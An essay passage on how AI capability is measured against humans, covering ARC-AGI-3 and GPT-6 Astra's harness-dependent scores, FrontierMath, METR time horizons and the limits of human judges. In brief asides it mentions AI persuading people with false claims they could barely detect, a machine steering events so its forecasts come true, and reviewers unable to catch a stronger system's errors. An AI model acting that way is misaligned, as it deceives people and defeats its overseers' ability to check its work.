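OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026). The scores OpenAI published that day included 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the games to measure intelligence as he defines it, by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

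The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only a basic grasp of objects, space, simple physics and other agents. They also simulated random play and, except in the easy opening levels, aimed for it to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries.

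To measure human performance, the foundation paid members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, with a $5 bonus for each game they finished. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky run could then distort the scores.

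If the baseline is h actions and the machine takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100 percent. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only moves in the game count as actions.

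The reference human is therefore an ordinary adult who succeeded, which is a higher standard than the typical performance of ordinary adults. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that at least two people solved each one. Players finished the game in 145 (42 percent) of the 342 human plays that ARC Prize published for the 25 demonstration games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on those games.

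*momom2's shortform* called the contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the foundation chose its method to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its rule for selecting games, but the rule does guarantee the human score of 100 percent. momom2 also objected that the scoring can't register superhuman performance, which is largely right. A machine that finishes every level in a tenth as many actions as the human baseline gets the same total as one that barely beats it.

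### Why Astra has two scores

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

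| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes Astra writes. The provider's harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

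OpenAI had investigated this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

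Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent on the private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two models released a few months apart.

The provider's harness arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. With it, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. It therefore learned these games from less experience than the median successful player. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game before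 bonuses.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman thought people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is the first AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

### Problems that specialists set

FrontierMath Tier 4 compares machines with specialists, who wrote its research-level mathematics problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, which corresponds to solving 42.

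No single person is likely to match that score, because a specialist in one area of mathematics may be unable to start a problem in another. The human benchmark here is a composite of the people who wrote the problems, similar to the composite in Good's definition. Within a few months in 2026, one model overtook ordinary adults at learning simple games and matched a panel of specialists at solving problems in their own fields.

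A perfect score on FrontierMath would not show that a machine is a better mathematician than the specialists, because someone had already judged each problem worth solving and knew its answer. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case a machine loses a mark for a correct answer. Epoch's revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

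Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to cover human abilities more evenly. Their 2025 paper compares a system with one well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. It divides each ability into narrower ones and tests these separately, often with tasks like those psychologists give people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
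| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that workarounds can mask some of these weaknesses and make a system seem more general than it is. A model that stores no new memories can reread a very long transcript, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web.

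The most serious objection is to adding up the points, which assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A secretary who reads perfectly but forgets every instruction overnight isn't half as good as a normal secretary. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0 because of its zero for storing memories, but a single point for memory would raise its score to 49 percent. Neither method is obviously right, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total.

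The cap of ten points also means that GPT-5 gets no extra credit for knowing about more subjects than any educated adult does, so the scale can show where a system falls short of a person but not where it exceeds one. GPT-5 is the latest model scored in the paper, and the models of late 2026 may have quite different profiles.

### Tasks measured in human working time

A scale based on time has no fixed top score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people as they do a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to one half. In a simplified version of the curve,

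P = 1 / (1 + t / H)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled human and H is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 94 percent of one-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a fifth of 64-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

In May 2026, METR said that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. This is another ceiling effect. Suppose a test's longest tasks are ten that each take people eight hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 6.7 of them on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 8. The model with the shorter horizon could easily score higher by luck.

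METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the human times for the added tasks are estimates. Timing people on tasks that last for weeks is slow and expensive.

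The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

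The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies partly on internal OpenAI data, which the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also describes. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The simplified curve predicts 93 percent success at three-hour tasks for a horizon of 40 hours.

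Some of this gap may come from the choice of humans used for comparison. When METR introduced its measure in 2025, it found that the programmers it hired took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in unfamiliar code as the people who maintained that code. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight. The rest may arise, as Naam argues, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to mark.

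### The jagged profile

AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Their abilities are uneven even within one job. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a model's training and 72 percent of technical questions. They succeeded at only 29 percent of requests to build training and testing environments and 25 percent of requests for code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that changes over time are hard to interpret, because its staff may hand over different tasks as the agents improve.

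In METR's November results, AI models did poorly on tasks that require judgement. They designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best when a computer can recognise success automatically, as it can for a program or a calculation but not for a promising research direction.

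HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test for which about 100 users wrote everyday tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and the rules for marking them. GPT-6 Astra scored 80 percent, up from 49.3 percent for a model released nine months earlier. The score measures how well Astra's work met the users' rules, so it doesn't mean that Astra does better than 80 percent of people.

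| Task | Result | Reference human |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games | Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels | Median of the ordinary adults who completed each level |
| Research-level mathematics | Astra scored 98% | The specialist who wrote each problem |
| Tasks in METR's suite | 50% success at about a working week | Skilled people, timed or estimated |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% success | A person who could do the task in that time |
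| Everyday errands | Astra scored 80% | None; users wrote the marking rules |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Worse than people | People who scored the same arguments |
| Designing tests of AI | None useful | None; METR's researchers judged the designs |

### Does a weak area disqualify a system?

A strict view is that a system with large gaps in its abilities isn't generally intelligent, however good it is elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* goes further and objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence". It argues that models reason well only in fields where they have both enough knowledge and automatic feedback, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. On this view, models' strengths are a collection of specialised skills.

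Astra's results weaken that argument. When the paper appeared, no model could score more than 0.5 percent on its games. Six months later, Astra worked out the rules of games designed to be unfamiliar and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. ARC Prize regards this as meaningful progress towards generalisation. The failures of judgement now support the strict view better than any inability to learn new rules does.

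On the opposing view, a jagged profile belongs to a different kind of mind, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, and people look jagged too when tested on mental arithmetic. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It placed the AI of 2025 about halfway between systems that are clearly dumber than people and systems for which "it depends on what you ask the AI to do". The models of late 2026 fit the second description much better. The supplement also notes that there was no exact day on which computers began to play chess at a human level.

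One can partly reconcile the two views by asking whether the weakness stops the system from doing the work. If a machine cannot form memories but keeps notes good enough to run a six-month project as well as a human manager, its lack of memory is just a difference from humans. If the project fails because the notes leave out something a person would have remembered, the machine has a real gap in its ability. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show both cases, since the same model surpasses the human baseline with one kind of memory support and falls well short of it with another.

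Poor judgement is harder to excuse as a difference rather than a weakness, because METR's researchers wanted tests they could use and got none. Law, medicine, management and research all depend on judgement, so a definition can't treat it as a single exceptional domain. If the weakness extends to those fields, these models do not "greatly exceed" people in virtually all domains, and so are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. The evidence that it does is still thin, since METR chose its judgement tasks for their relevance to AI research.

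### Contests and open problems

Once a machine gets full marks on every test that people can write, researchers need other ways to measure how far it exceeds humans. A top score on a research test isn't enough, even if the test looks suited to superintelligence. The Swedish company Unizen AI reports an unofficial score of 79.86 out of 100 for its software on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks, which would beat every AI system in the benchmark's original paper. Even if the score is accurate, it is no evidence of general intelligence, because the software has no language model and solves each task with a mathematical model that the company built for that task.

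A direct contest needs no answer key, since the players set the difficulty for each other. Chess engines, and the AI in the persuasion experiments, showed their superiority this way. But a contest measures the size of a lead only if the weaker side sometimes wins. If a machine wins 100 games in a row against the human champion, statisticians can be fairly confident only that the champion's expected score is below about 3 percent, or that the machine leads by at least 600 Elo points. After 1,000 straight wins, the minimum lead rises to about 1,000 points. The true lead could be far larger in both cases. Games between machines don't show how a human would have done. Many important activities, such as raising a child or running a hospital, also have no agreed way to pick a winner.

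Open problems avoid FrontierMath's limit because nobody knows the answers in advance. A solution is often much easier to check than to find. It may take a while to discover that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but one multiplication confirms it. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results of this kind, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in one batch, many of them with proofs in Lean.

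A correct solution to an open problem shows that the machine did something that nobody who tried had managed, but many open problems have had few serious attempts. A company can also try thousands of problems and announce only the successes, so outsiders need to know how many it attempted. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. The bigger limitation is that AI already does best on problems with checkable answers, and solving even a hundred of them wouldn't show that a machine is good at choosing which problems matter.

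### Forecasts and teams

Forecasts can test judgement about messier subjects, such as whether a new drug will pass its trial or a government will lose its majority. The answer is unknown when the forecast is made but can be checked a year later. Forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 80 percent gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better.

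Small advantages in forecasting take many questions to detect. Suppose every event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and a machine always forecasts 50 percent while a person always forecasts 60. The machine's average score is better by only 0.01, and that lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Chance also limits how large a lead can be. A superintelligence can't predict a fair coin better than a child who says 50 percent, so a narrow lead may mean only that the subject is unpredictable. Questions about 2050 can't be scored until 2050, and a machine that can influence events might make its own forecasts come true.

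Once a machine surpasses every individual, the next comparison is with a team. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 mathematicians and strong students to solve easier FrontierMath problems in small groups, with 4.5 hours and internet access. The model o4-mini solved 22 percent of the problems. This was more than the groups' average of 19 percent, but less than the 35 percent they solved collectively, counting every problem that at least one group solved.

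Larger teams are too expensive to hire for a test, so companies have looked for indirect evidence. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's members or 30 percent of its computing power. The answers estimate how much agents add to a team, not how well agents would perform without one. The same staff said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. Another approach is to compare an organisation's progress with and without AI. A heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so this figure depends on assumptions.

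### When nobody can judge the answer

All these methods need something that settles the result, such as a win, a valid proof or an event. Fletcher and Khan point out that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is incomplete. If a machine writes a plan to reform a pension system, there may be no win or proof to settle whether the plan is good, and its effects may take forty years to appear. People then have to judge the plan by reading it.

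Human judges' verdicts become less reliable as the machine gets further ahead of them. METR's researchers are good judges of whether they can use a new test, so their rejection of the AI-designed ones is convincing. If a far more capable AI had designed the tests, the same rejection might mean that the researchers had missed the point. Marking philosophical arguments against expert opinion has a similar flaw, because a machine that understood the arguments better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Human approval is also unreliable, since people in the persuasion experiments could barely tell when an AI's claims were false.

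One partial remedy is for an examiner to test the reviewers by hiding 40 known mistakes in a machine's reports and counting how many they find. If they find 30, they are catching about three quarters of mistakes of that kind. But the examiner can plant only mistakes that people already understand, so the result is little evidence of whether reviewers would catch the errors of a mind that knows more than the examiner does. Another partial remedy is to break a plan into claims that people can check separately, such as how many workers will retire each year and what their pensions will cost. This can expose a false figure, but a plan can still be bad when every figure in it is right.
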